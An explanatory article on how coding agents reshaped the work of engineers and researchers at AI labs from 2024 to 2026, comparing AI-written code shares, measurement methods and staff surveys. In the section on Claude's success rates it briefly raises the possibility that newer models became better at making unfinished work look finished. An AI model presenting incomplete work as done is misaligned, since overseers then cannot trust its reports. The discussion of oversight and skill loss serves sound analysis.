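# How coding agents changed the work of AI lab staff, 2024–2026

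## What did technical staff at AI labs do before coding agents?

AI labs are the companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their technical staff (engineers and researchers) produce large amounts of software, and until early 2025 they typed most of it themselves. Then coding agents took over much of the typing. These are AI systems that edit files and run programs and tests over many steps, without a human typing the code. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. How much coding agents change a lab depends on how much of its technical staff's work was writing code before.

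### Making a frontier model

Staff first collect and filter a vast body of text, connect thousands of chips into a cluster, and write the software that splits one training job across all of them. Then comes pretraining, a run of weeks or months in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. A pretrained model is fluent but hard to steer, so in a stage called post-training, staff train it further on example answers and on human ratings of its own answers. Other staff test what the model can do and what harm it could cause, and others put it into a product.

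The credits of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) are unusually detailed about who did what. For pretraining, they list 36 people under data, 14 under the software for distributed training, 8 under hardware correctness, and 15 under optimisation and architecture, the work closest to the popular idea of AI research. They also list 24 people under "Training run babysitting", the job of watching the run and repairing whatever broke. These include all 14 of the distributed-training people and 7 of the 15 who worked on optimisation and architecture. The credits don't record how many hours each person spent on this, but they show that some of the people who designed the model also monitored its training.

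### Scientists, engineers and the overlap between them

Anthropic divides model-building into engineering and research. Engineering is writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

Job titles loosely follow the division between designing experiments and building them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with lab staff and outside experts, describes both roles. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and divide computing power between projects. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets. Software engineers work less directly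 on experiments. For example, Anthropic's listing for a *Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools* describes someone who builds the applications and infrastructure that researchers use to run their experiments.

The labs played down the distinctions between research and engineering roles. On its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, Anthropic gave every research and engineering hire the title "Member of Technical Staff" and noted that engineers were often first authors of its papers. It also listed one job under both titles, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*. Google DeepMind described research engineers in a job listing as the bridge between research ideas and large-scale systems. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) collected similar descriptions from OpenAI and Meta, including an account by a new research scientist at Meta whose job resembled that of a mid-level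 software engineer.

Most of this evidence is recruiting material, and labs have an obvious reason to promise engineers a share in the research, but interviews support the same conclusion. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for about an hour each for the research group Epoch AI. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs, and the rest came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up. One said that anyone in the field who was not doing engineering was "almost always directly managing people who are doing the engineering".

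### One experiment from idea to result

Another of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each piece of a text to the other pieces, and the computation it needs grows steeply as the text gets longer. Sparse attention reduces that computation by skipping most pairs of pieces. The project serves here as an example, with the steps filled in from the other interviewees' remarks.

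It begins with the question of whether the model can skip those pairs and stay as accurate. Picking a question worth a month of work takes research taste, the judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. One interviewee observed that a dull choice at this point spoils all the work that follows. The researcher then predicts how much some measure will change and designs a test with two distinct outcomes, so that the result favours one hypothesis over another. The written design is in effect a specification, a statement of what a piece of work must achieve and how someone will check that it has. Choosing the question and designing the test don't involve much code.

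To implement the idea, the researcher writes code that replaces the attention component in an existing model, usually starting with the simplest version that could work and adding complexity gradually. If the idea is about speed, the researcher then times the program, finds the slow part and rewrites it. Code meant for colleagues goes into a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase. Someone else reads and tests it, which is called code review, and then merges or rejects it.

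Debugging also involves writing code, along with a good deal of investigation. One interviewee expected about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method. Another said the usual way to trace a fault in a large system is to go back to a single machine, check that a model known to work still trains there, then reintroduce the complications one at a time. With the worst bugs, the program finishes without an error message but the numbers are wrong.

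Running the experiment required some code, mainly scripts to submit and monitor jobs, but much of the effort was clerical. The sparse-attention researcher kept a large spreadsheet of planned runs and their timetable. A colleague in the field launched batches of experiments and then made sure none stopped when a machine failed. The burden depended on scale, and people who ran small experiments barely mentioned it.

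Analysis means working out what caused the results. A model might score 50% on some subtask, and a researcher reading through its answers might trace most of the errors to one recurring behavior. A little code helps, but most of the work is reading. Someone then has to decide, without writing any code, whether to adopt the change, test it at a larger scale, drop it or run another experiment.

Two of the seven steps, implementation and debugging, consisted of writing code, and the running step took some scripting. The steps rarely happened in order, because a bug or an odd result partway through a project started a smaller cycle with its own hypothesis and test.

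Two published accounts of this process use the same six categories but define "designing experiments" differently. Owen includes programming and debugging, because his interviewees considered a design to be a working implementation. Toner and colleagues count designing experiments as scientists' work. This difference in definition is the only reason the two reports seem to disagree about who wrote the code.

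### Where the hours went around 2024

No proper time-use data exist for technical staff at AI labs in 2024. Toner and colleagues note that little research exists on what AI research and development consists of. Owen did not measure hours either, and recommended screen recording as a next step. Researchers also lacked a shared list of tasks to measure. O\*NET, the standard American database of occupations, describes the nearest job with entries such as "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly anything a lab employee might do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offered a first list of more than sixty more specific tasks, but by then labs were already using coding agents.

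Owen's interviews give a rough ordering of tasks by the time they took. All eight participants described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Six stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest these took little dedicated time. The few numerical estimates vary widely. One participant put debugging at about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails. Another guessed that an AI able to implement and run well-defined experiments would take over 60% of their working hours, while a third thought it would save hours or days in a project of several months. The last two estimates are guesses about a hypothetical AI by people with different jobs, and the senior participants already spent less time on code because they managed others.

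Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They said that coding time typically limited small experiments, while computing power and run time limited large ones. Faster coding would therefore have helped most with small experiments.

The available percentages come from outside the labs. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed software developers at Microsoft in June and July 2024 about how they had spent their last five workdays. They spent about 12% of the week on communication and meetings, 11% on coding new features, 9% on debugging, 6% on designing systems and 5% on code review. In their ideal week, they would spend 20% on coding and 15% on design. The 484 respondents were 8% of those invited, and all worked at one company, which was in the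 middle of a security push.

The 11% share is low in large part because it counts only active coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) gathers several such surveys and finds 11–16% for active coding, but more than 60% in a study that also counted related work such as debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). In a 40-hour week, that is the difference between about five hours and more than 24. Estimates of freed hours, the working time that people no longer spend on tasks agents have taken over, depend on the same definition. An agent that only writes new features frees part of a day each week, while one that also debugs could free three days, less the time spent supervising it. Owen's interviews suggest that lab researchers were closer to the upper figure, but nobody measured it.

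*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) used screen recordings to examine how open-source developers spent their time. Staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, labelled recordings of work on 74 tasks. Developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and were idle somewhat more. So even early tools, which were weak by the standards of 2026, changed the mix of activities, though these developers were not lab employees.

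### From copied snippets to delegated work

Anthropic's account of its own tools outlines what happened next. The first row adds GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool also widely used by programmers outside the labs.

| Period | What the AI did | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| From 2021 | Suggested the next lines inside the editor | Typed the rest |
| 2023 to early 2025 | Wrote short snippets in a chat window | Copied them into the editor, ran them, fixed them |
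| From February 2025 | Edited files and ran code, after the research preview of Anthropic's agent Claude Code | Gave instructions and reviewed the changes |
| 2026 | Worked for hours and passed tasks on to other agents | Set the goal and checked the result |

The big change comes between the second and third rows. When the AI could only suggest code, a person had to copy it over, run it and report any errors back. Once the AI could run code, it could also find and fix its own mistakes, and it became practical to delegate, meaning to hand a task to an agent with or without checking the work later. Anthropic illustrates the growth since then with the length of software tasks its models could complete. Length means the time a skilled person would need, which can differ a lot from how long the agent runs. The best Claude model could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour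 and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. OpenAI's staff moved in the same direction with Codex, the company's agent. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes the change as a move from chat and web search to delegated work.

### Code share, output per person and the pace of progress

Public statements about coding agents often slide between three quantities that can move quite independently.

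The share of AI-written code is the fraction of code that a lab attributes to an AI system, and labs count it differently. Even a perfect count would be a poor measure of productivity. For example, an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 20 while an agent writes 80. The AI share would be 80%, but the amount of code would be unchanged. If the engineer still wrote 100 lines and the agent added 400, the share would also be 80%, but there would be five times as much code.

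Output per person is how much each employee gets done. The usual measure is uplift, which is output with AI divided by what the same person would produce without it, so 1.5x means 50% more. Lines of code are a poor measure of output. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July analysis of that figure, METR (2026) separates the rise in code from the uplift in a researcher's whole output, partly because people spend more of their time coding once it takes less effort. Speed is also a poor measure, because people can finish a task much faster even when it was barely worth doing. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of 3x, while the same respondents put the change in the value of their work at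 only 1.4x to 2x.

How quickly AI models improve depends on people's output, computing power and how long experiments take to run. Speeding up one part of a process helps the whole only as far as the remaining parts allow (Amdahl's law). One of the researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024 said that experiments at the labs were already queuing for chips.

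## How much of the labs' code do agents write?

AI systems now write most of the new code at Anthropic and Google. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines of code Anthropic merged, and Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code. At Google DeepMind, people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes in the autumn of 2026. These figures are compatible because an engineer can steer a change without writing any of the code, by telling an agent what to build, reading the result and asking for corrections.

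### Three ways to count

One measure dates from the days of code completion. The editor counts the characters the programmer typed and the characters in suggestions the programmer accepted. *AI in Software Engineering at Google* (2024), by Google's Satish Chandra and Maxim Tabachnyk, divides the accepted characters by the total of both, excluding pasted text.

That formula doesn't suit agents, which edit files directly rather than offering suggestions. A lab can instead count merged lines, tracing each one to the person or AI system that wrote it. Or it can calculate the fraction of pull requests that agents opened by themselves, counting each request once regardless of size.

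Suppose an engineer merges ten pull requests in a week, containing 1,000 lines of equal length:

| How the change came about | Pull requests | Lines | Lines written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent picked up a bug report overnight and opened the pull request itself | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| The engineer directed an agent | 6 | 660 | 660 |
| The engineer typed in an editor with code completion | 3 | 300 | 120 |

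The editor's records cover only the 300 lines in the bottom row. AI supplied 120 of them, so the share of accepted suggestions is 40%. Across all merged lines, AI wrote 820 out of 1,000, or 82%. An agent opened one of the ten pull requests, or 10%. The engineer contributed to nine of the ten changes, so it would be just as accurate to report that 90% of changes involved a person.

### Why Anthropic gives both 80% and 90%

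Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged at Anthropic before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, and its share passed 80% within about 15 months. But Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code.

According to Anthropic, the leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged to production, the code the company relies on. If an agent in the invented example also wrote 1,000 lines of scripts that week to convert files and plot results, and the engineer deleted them on Friday, AI would have written 1,820 of 2,000 lines by the leaders' count, or 91%. Researchers write a lot of throwaway code, so this wider count may describe their work better, but it is harder to check because deleted scripts leave little trace.

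Anthropic gives two reasons to think that the 80% figure is conservative. Its attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include files that other software generated. The share that people wrote by hand must therefore be less than 20%.

It may be much smaller. Merged code per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024, so the lines not credited to Claude could have grown by as much as 60% (a fifth of eight is 1.6). If people had typed all of those lines, they would be typing more than they did before they had agents, which is hard to believe at a company where some staff report going months without writing code. The calculation is rough because it applies a company-wide share to a typical engineer, but it suggests that machines also produced many of the unattributed lines, which makes the leaders' 90% more plausible.

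### Google's rise from a quarter to three quarters

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google later said the share had reached 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

Google's measure is less clear. In April 2025 Pichai said that well over 30% of the company's code involved people accepting solutions suggested by AI. That description could cover a change that AI wrote entirely, or one where an engineer accepted a few suggestions and typed the rest.

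Chandra and Tabachnyk reported in June 2024 that code completion supplied 50% of characters, twice the share that Pichai gave for new code four months later. The gap more likely comes from different definitions than from Google's engineers halving their use of AI. The completion formula covers only what happens as someone types in an editor, but code also reaches the codebase in other ways, such as pasting.

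The later rise is probably real, since it is large and Anthropic saw a similar one. But during those 18 months Google's engineers moved from accepting suggestions to approving whole changes, so they may have given an "accepted" line much less attention in 2026 than in 2024. The percentages also cover all of Google, including Search, advertising and Android, not just the people who build its Gemini models.

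### OpenAI counts users and hours

OpenAI's best-known figures measure how much its staff use agents, not how much of its code agents write. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, reports that figure for June 2026 and notes that every number comes from OpenAI itself. The underlying study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), describes Codex use inside the company as nearly universal. It is by OpenAI researchers and academics, two of whom worked on it as paid contractors. The users include lawyers as well as engineers, and someone who asks Codex one question a week may count as a user.

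In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Codex users wrote almost all of the company's new code. That includes code they typed themselves, so Codex's own share could be very small if each engineer used it for only one small task.

Johnston and colleagues also measured output tokens, the small chunks of text that a model produces. OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many in June 2026 as in November 2025. That is strong evidence of heavier use, but token counts don't measure how much of the text ended up in the codebase. An agent can produce many tokens while searching for a bug and then change a single line.

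By mid-August 2026, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday in OpenAI's research teams, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Agents accounted for 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or 76%. This is close to Google's 75%, but it measures working time rather than code. One researcher can run several agents at once, and an agent might spend its day on an experiment that produces no code.

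OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), which reported this ratio, also says that researchers were contributing code faster and that agents were succeeding more often at complex tasks. Its sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), counts lines of code changed as one measure of research output. These measures of volume and success support the view that agents write a great deal of OpenAI's code, but they don't give a percentage to compare with Anthropic's.

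### Meta's targets

Most figures cited for Meta are forecasts or goals. In April 2025 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg guessed that AI would do perhaps half of the company's software development within a year. In 2026 Business Insider reported on internal documents that set targets for particular groups. One group wanted 65% of its engineers to write more than 75% of their code with AI in the first half of the year.

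The group could meet that target even if AI wrote just under half of its code, assuming every engineer wrote the same amount and the remaining 35% used no AI (65% of 75% is about 49%). "With AI" may also include code that an engineer wrote with some assistance. The target also gives employees a reason to use the tool whether or not it helps, so meeting it would reflect compliance as well as usefulness.

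In January 2026, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025. The figure doesn't show how much of Meta's code AI wrote.

### Engineers who say AI writes everything

Some lab employees say agents write all of their code. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in December 2025 that he had merged 259 pull requests in thirty days and that Claude Code had written every line. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said in January 2026 that he no longer wrote code. Anthropic quotes an unnamed employee who had gone about five months without writing any.

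There is no particular reason to doubt these accounts, which show that by the end of 2025 at least some experienced engineers could do their whole job without typing code. But they are poor evidence about everyone else. Cherny runs the product he was describing, knows its quirks better than almost anyone, and works on a codebase his team has built around it. When Fortune asked Anthropic about the company as a whole in January 2026, a spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90%.

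Heavy users also have an outsized effect on a company's share of AI-written code. If nine people on a team of ten each type 50 lines a day and the tenth merges 1,300 lines a day that agents wrote, AI writes 74% of the team's code, even though the other nine don't use agents. This is clearly not the situation at Anthropic, because the amount of code its typical engineer merges has risen so much. For other companies, a high share on its own doesn't show that most engineers have changed how they work.

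### How much agents do without steering

Cherny's 259 pull requests averaged more than eight a day, and he still had to decide what each one was for. None of the shares of lines or characters measure that work, but Google DeepMind has come closer to doing so.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report for one of its models, examined the automation of the company's own research. It found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, and that people remained involved even though some components were becoming automated. According to accounts of the report, agents produced 7.5% of pull requests in April 2026 and 11.9% in September.

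Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure is almost certainly the remainder of the same count that gave 11.9% (100% − 11.9% = 88.1%), so it should not be counted as separate evidence.

However, "needed" is too strong a word. The remaining 88% includes every change in which a person took part, whether an engineer typed 500 lines, sent an agent a single correction, or steered out of habit when the agent would have managed alone. The share that would have failed without a person is probably lower, though nobody has measured it. Even when an agent produces a pull request by itself, a person may still review it before it is merged.

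The agents' share rose by 4.4 percentage points in five months. If it kept gaining the same number of points each month, it would reach half of all pull requests in about three and a half years. If it kept growing by the same proportion (59% every five months), it would reach half in about 16 months. Two measurements are too few to show which pattern the growth follows.

Companies also have different incentives in the different documents where they report these numbers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sell coding agents, so a high share of AI-written code is good advertising. In a safety report, a low number is more reassuring, because the report assesses, among other things, whether AI is close to automating AI research, which the company treats as a danger. These incentives don't prove that any figure is wrong, but they may help explain why the same company can emphasise 75% in one place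 and 12% in another.

### How often Claude succeeds without correction

Anthropic studies steering by looking at Claude Code sessions, in which a user gives the agent work and can step in along the way. It sorts the sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems, where the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer will look like. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly completes the user's tasks without needing corrections.

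For the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In Anthropic's example of such a problem, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash after a routine upgrade, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days for a person.

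The main weakness of this measure is that a Claude model decides which sessions count as successes. The judge may miss the same errors as the model whose work it is judging, and it can't account for a bug discovered a week later. Anthropic doesn't report how often the judge agrees with human reviewers on these sessions. If the judge were equally lenient throughout, the 76% would be too high but the improvement would still be real. However, newer models may have become better at making unfinished work look finished, in which case some of the improvement would not be real.

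The mix of tasks also changed. As engineers come to trust an agent, they tend to give it harder problems, which would lower the success rate. But they also learn which problems suit it and how to describe them, which would raise the rate. Anthropic cautions that such changes can affect the rate in the short term. These changes seem unlikely to explain a rise of 50 points, particularly since Anthropic's staff had also been correcting Claude and taking over from it less and less often over the preceding year.

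Even with a 76% success rate on open-ended sessions, someone has to check every session or accept some errors, because about one in four fails and the engineer doesn't know in advance which ones. The rate also can't be compared with DeepMind's 11.9%, because a user chose the task in every successful session, and that alone might count as human involvement under a strict definition of steering.

### Amodei's forecast of 90%

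In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve months. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

If the forecast was about software in general, it was wrong on timing. Even at Google, which is among the companies best placed to automate its programming, AI wrote about half of new code in autumn 2025 and three quarters in spring 2026.

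In October 2025, Amodei defended a narrower version of the prediction, saying it had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Whether it had depends on how the code is counted. Three months later, Anthropic's spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90%, which reaches the forecast 90% only at its upper end. The company's measured share of merged lines was still "more than 80%" in May 2026, eight months after the first deadline. Because attribution is incomplete, the true figure may have passed 90% by then, and it probably had if throwaway scripts are included. For production code at his own company, Amodei seems to have been early by a few months to a year.

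That is a fairly small error for a forecast made when Claude's measured share had only just risen above the low single digits. Many programmers thought Amodei's claim was absurd at the time, but they were more wrong than he was.

He also said, though this received less attention than the percentage, that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted to build and make the overall design decisions, and that AI would make them more productive as long as those parts of the job remained. DeepMind's count of pull requests fits that part of the forecast well, because 18 months later people were still shaping almost nine in ten changes, including many in which an AI system had written the code.

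## What do lab engineers say has happened to their work?

The best source on what people did in a code change is the staff themselves, because a count of pull requests can show only that a person took part. Anthropic has asked its own staff in the most detail. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published in December 2025, combines a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and an analysis of 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions. The survey was done in August 2025, six months after the research preview of Claude Code, when Anthropic's best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The answers therefore describe an early stage of the change.

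### Who answered, and what the form asked

Anthropic posted the survey in several internal Slack channels and got 68 responses. It also messaged 207 people on 20 selected research and product teams, and 64 (31%) replied. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. Both methods favour people with strong feelings about Claude, and the Slack responses have no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the post.

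The first item on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name, so employees knew they could be identified when they told their employer how useful they found its main product. Anthropic accepts that this may have inflated the praise. The complaints deserve extra weight because nothing about the arrangement encouraged them.

For most of the percentages, respondents chose one of five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), so an average such as 59% depends on the number Anthropic assigned to each band. That number was presumably the midpoint, which would count someone whose true answer was zero as 10%. The productivity question had one option for getting less done and six for getting more done. 14% of respondents chose the highest option, "more than 100%", and counting them as +200% instead of +100% would raise the average by 14 points.

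The figures for 2024 rely on memory, because staff estimated in August 2025 how much they had used AI a year earlier and how much it had helped. The question about 2024 covered "Claude/other AI tools", while the one about 2025 covered only Claude. If some staff used a rival's tool in 2024, the survey slightly understates the growth in their use of Claude.

### Use and self-rated gains

On average, respondents said the share of their work that involved AI had risen from 28% to 59% in a year. They put their productivity gain at 20% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Anthropic correctly describes both measures as having more than doubled, but the productivity figure is easy to misread as a doubling of output. Someone who goes from 1.2 to 1.5 times their unaided output produces 25% more than before.

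Anthropic also counted merged pull requests, a measure that didn't depend on memory. The number per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. The company takes this as rough support for the survey. The direction matches, but 67% is much more than 25%. The two periods may not match, and the additional pull requests may have been smaller or less important than the earlier ones. Staff could also have underestimated their gains, though METR's experiment found that experienced open-source developers overestimated how much AI had helped them. Anthropic responds that its staff had learned to avoid giving Claude the kinds of task that slowed those developers down, such as work that depends on unwritten knowledge of a large codebase.

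Debugging was the most common daily use (55% of respondents), followed by getting Claude to explain existing code (42%) and building new features (37%). In almost every category of task, people reported spending a little less time and producing considerably more. The questions covered all the work in a category, so an engineer can spend slightly less of the week on debugging and still fix many more bugs.

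The averages for time include both people who saved a lot of it and people who spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. The second group had to clean up its code or work to understand a program they hadn't written. For a few, the extra time was a good sign. One person now persisted with tasks that they would previously have given up on immediately. The form had no question about what people did with the time they saved.

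Respondents estimated that no one would have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, that comes to about 16% of everything they did. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, additional tests and small repairs to annoying tools, which staff called "papercuts". One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem. Much of this extra work was probably less valuable than their other work, because nobody had previously thought it worth a person's time. Exploratory experiments may be an exception, since even one that takes little effort can lead to an important finding.

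### What people delegated and what they kept

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. This was the lowest option on the form, so it includes both people who could delegate nothing and people who could delegate a day's work each week. The form didn't define "fully delegate", so some respondents may have taken it to mean that nobody checks the result, and others that a quick look is enough. Either way, most respondents in 2025 were using Claude for much of the day and supervising it closely.

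In the interviews, people said they were happy to delegate work that was much easier to check than to do, and work where mistakes didn't matter much. One engineer sent throwaway debugging and research code straight to Claude, but personally handled design problems and anything conceptually difficult. Researchers who worked this way could delegate much of their programming without trusting Claude with anything important.

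People gave Claude simple jobs in areas they knew little about, such as a routine infrastructure problem for someone who had never properly learned Linux. But they kept jobs that relied on years of undocumented knowledge about their own team's code, because explaining the background would take longer than doing the work. Components that were largely separate from the rest of a project were easier to hand over, presumably because they needed less explanation. One person rarely used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes.

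These reasons can conflict, because Claude's help is most useful outside a person's own field, where that person is worst at spotting its mistakes. Some engineers used it mainly for peripheral work, while others stuck to areas they understood well enough to check. A security engineer gave a good argument for the second approach, describing a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior colleague might suggest. Someone without security experience would probably have accepted it.

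Engineers delegated some work for reasons unrelated to Claude's ability, so even a perfect measure of what an agent can do wouldn't have predicted exactly what they gave it. Respondents said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves, and one said they used Claude less the more exciting a task was.

People consistently kept high-level thinking and design for themselves, particularly decisions that depended on taste or on knowing how the company worked. Design and planning also showed the smallest productivity gains in the survey. But many interviewees described the boundary between what they kept and what they delegated as a "moving target". One compared the shift to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and eventually for the daily commute, following its directions without question. The comparison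 explains well how trust grows, but unlike a bad route, which a driver notices within the hour, a bug in a training program can go unnoticed for months.

### What the transcripts add

Anthropic compared transcripts of individual Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025, using an analysis tool designed to protect privacy.

| Measure | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human turns (messages from the person), average per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |
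| Longest run of actions without human input, average per transcript | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Difficulty on a scale of 1 to 5, average | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Transcripts that involved new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Transcripts that involved code design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

An action here means editing a file, running a command or using another tool. Troubleshooting a faulty Python import is typical of tasks averaging 3.2 for difficulty, and building a caching system is typical of tasks averaging 3.8.

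The first two rows are better evidence than anything in the survey that people were steering less, because they don't rely on anyone's memory or goodwill. Tasks also became harder, which is evidence against the other explanation for fewer messages per session, that people were splitting their work into smaller, easier pieces.

The last two rows show how the mix of sessions changed, not how much work people did. If staff ran 1,000 sessions in February and 5,000 in August, sessions on new features would have risen from 143 to 1,845, a thirteenfold increase. If the total had stayed at 1,000, they would have risen to only 369. With the fivefold increase in total sessions, even a task whose share fell from 20% to 10% would have grown from 200 sessions to 500. Anthropic sampled the transcripts in a way that preserves the mix but not the total, so the number of sessions on each task can't be worked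 out from the shares.

Even the totals wouldn't show how many features the company built. If an engineer wrote a feature by hand in February and delegated a similar one in August, the number of sessions would rise even though the number of features built stayed the same. The users may also have changed, since Claude Code was new in February and the people using it then were probably more enthusiastic than average.

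The rise in planning is in tension with the interviews, in which people said they kept design for themselves. Planning still accounts for only one in ten transcripts, and in those sessions Claude may draft a plan that the engineer then rewrites. But the rise suggests that the division of work between engineers and Claude was changing at the time of the interviews.

Teams at Anthropic used Claude for different things. Anthropic classified each August transcript by its main task and found that new features made up 54.6% of the pretraining team's use, many of them additional experiments. The security team spent 48.9% of its sessions on understanding code, mostly to assess its security implications. The teams working on post-training and on alignment and safety did the most front-end work, often to build charts of their data, but it made up only about 7% of their sessions. Fixes for minor annoyances,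 or "papercuts", accounted for 8.6% of sessions across the company.

The pattern fits what staff said about becoming "full-stack", meaning able to work on every layer of a product. One engineer who normally worked on servers surprised the company's designers by building a complicated user interface, and credited Claude. Non-engineers at OpenAI also took on technical work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of what the company's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding.

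### From writing code to reviewing it

Many of the engineers Anthropic interviewed said they were becoming managers of AI agents. One estimated that their job had shifted by at least 70% from writing new code to reviewing and revising code. This often-repeated figure is one person's guess, and the survey had no question that could confirm it. Another expected to be accountable one day for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes".

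Engineers disagreed about whether this was a better job. One with 25 years of experience said it was the end of an era, because being good at programming had been a large part of their satisfaction at work. A colleague found prompting Claude all day much less fun than putting on music and building something. Others were surprised that they didn't mind. One had assumed they loved writing code, but discovered that they loved having the finished program. In 2025, people who enjoyed programming could still keep the interesting parts and delegate the dull ones. That gets harder as agents take on more, especially if colleagues who delegate everything produce far more.

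Some interviewees' relationships with colleagues also changed, but about half reported no change in how their team worked together. Claude had become the first place to take a question, and one employee sent it 80–90% of theirs. Another said they relied on their team 80% less than before, but called the remaining 20% crucial. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but conceded that they got better answers and learned faster. Senior staff may also have relied on those questions to find out what their juniors didn't understand.

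By May 2026, one employee had described the loss more precisely, in a comment that Anthropic included in *When AI builds itself*. The employee said that work had run on a "gift economy of small favors", such as helping someone get a script running. Each favour left one person owing the other a little and made both a little more aware of each other. Claude is faster and nobody owes it anything, so people have one less reason to talk to each other.

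Few of the interviewees felt able to predict their own careers. Some planned to specialise more because they thought reviewing an AI system's work properly would take deeper expertise than writing code had. Others expected to spend more time getting people to agree on what to build. One felt optimistic in the short term but thought AI would eventually do everything and make them irrelevant.

### The worry about losing skills

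Engineers who mainly supervise need to recognise bad code, which they learned to do by writing code themselves. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One interviewee said the skill gets lost because Claude goes straight to the problem, whereas someone debugging by hand also reads a lot of code and documentation irrelevant to the bug, and so learns how the whole system works. Another engineer was less concerned about their own abilities than about oversight, because rusty skills would make it harder to use AI safely on important work.

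Some staff occasionally did tasks by hand for practice, even when they knew Claude could manage them. One said that testing ideas more quickly had sped up their learning. Another said their skills were declining, but saw no need for them and thought they would come back if necessary. That is probably true when someone knows they need a skill again, but a reviewer who has lost the ability to spot a certain kind of error won't know they need it.

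A more ambitious reply was that plain English is simply the next programming language, because programming has always moved away from the machine. Early programmers managed memory by hand. Modern languages do it automatically, and hardly anyone regrets the change, although most engineers no longer understand memory very well. But programmers can ignore memory management because modern languages do it reliably, whereas in 2025 these same engineers said they had to check most of what Claude wrote. The argument gets stronger as agents make fewer mistakes. One engineer objected that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will someday go back to how it was.

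Anthropic ran an experiment that bears on part of this disagreement. It recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. The engineers used Trio to build two features, with or without AI help, and then took a quiz. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic concluded that working faster with AI may leave people with weaker debugging and checking skills, which they need to oversee the AI.

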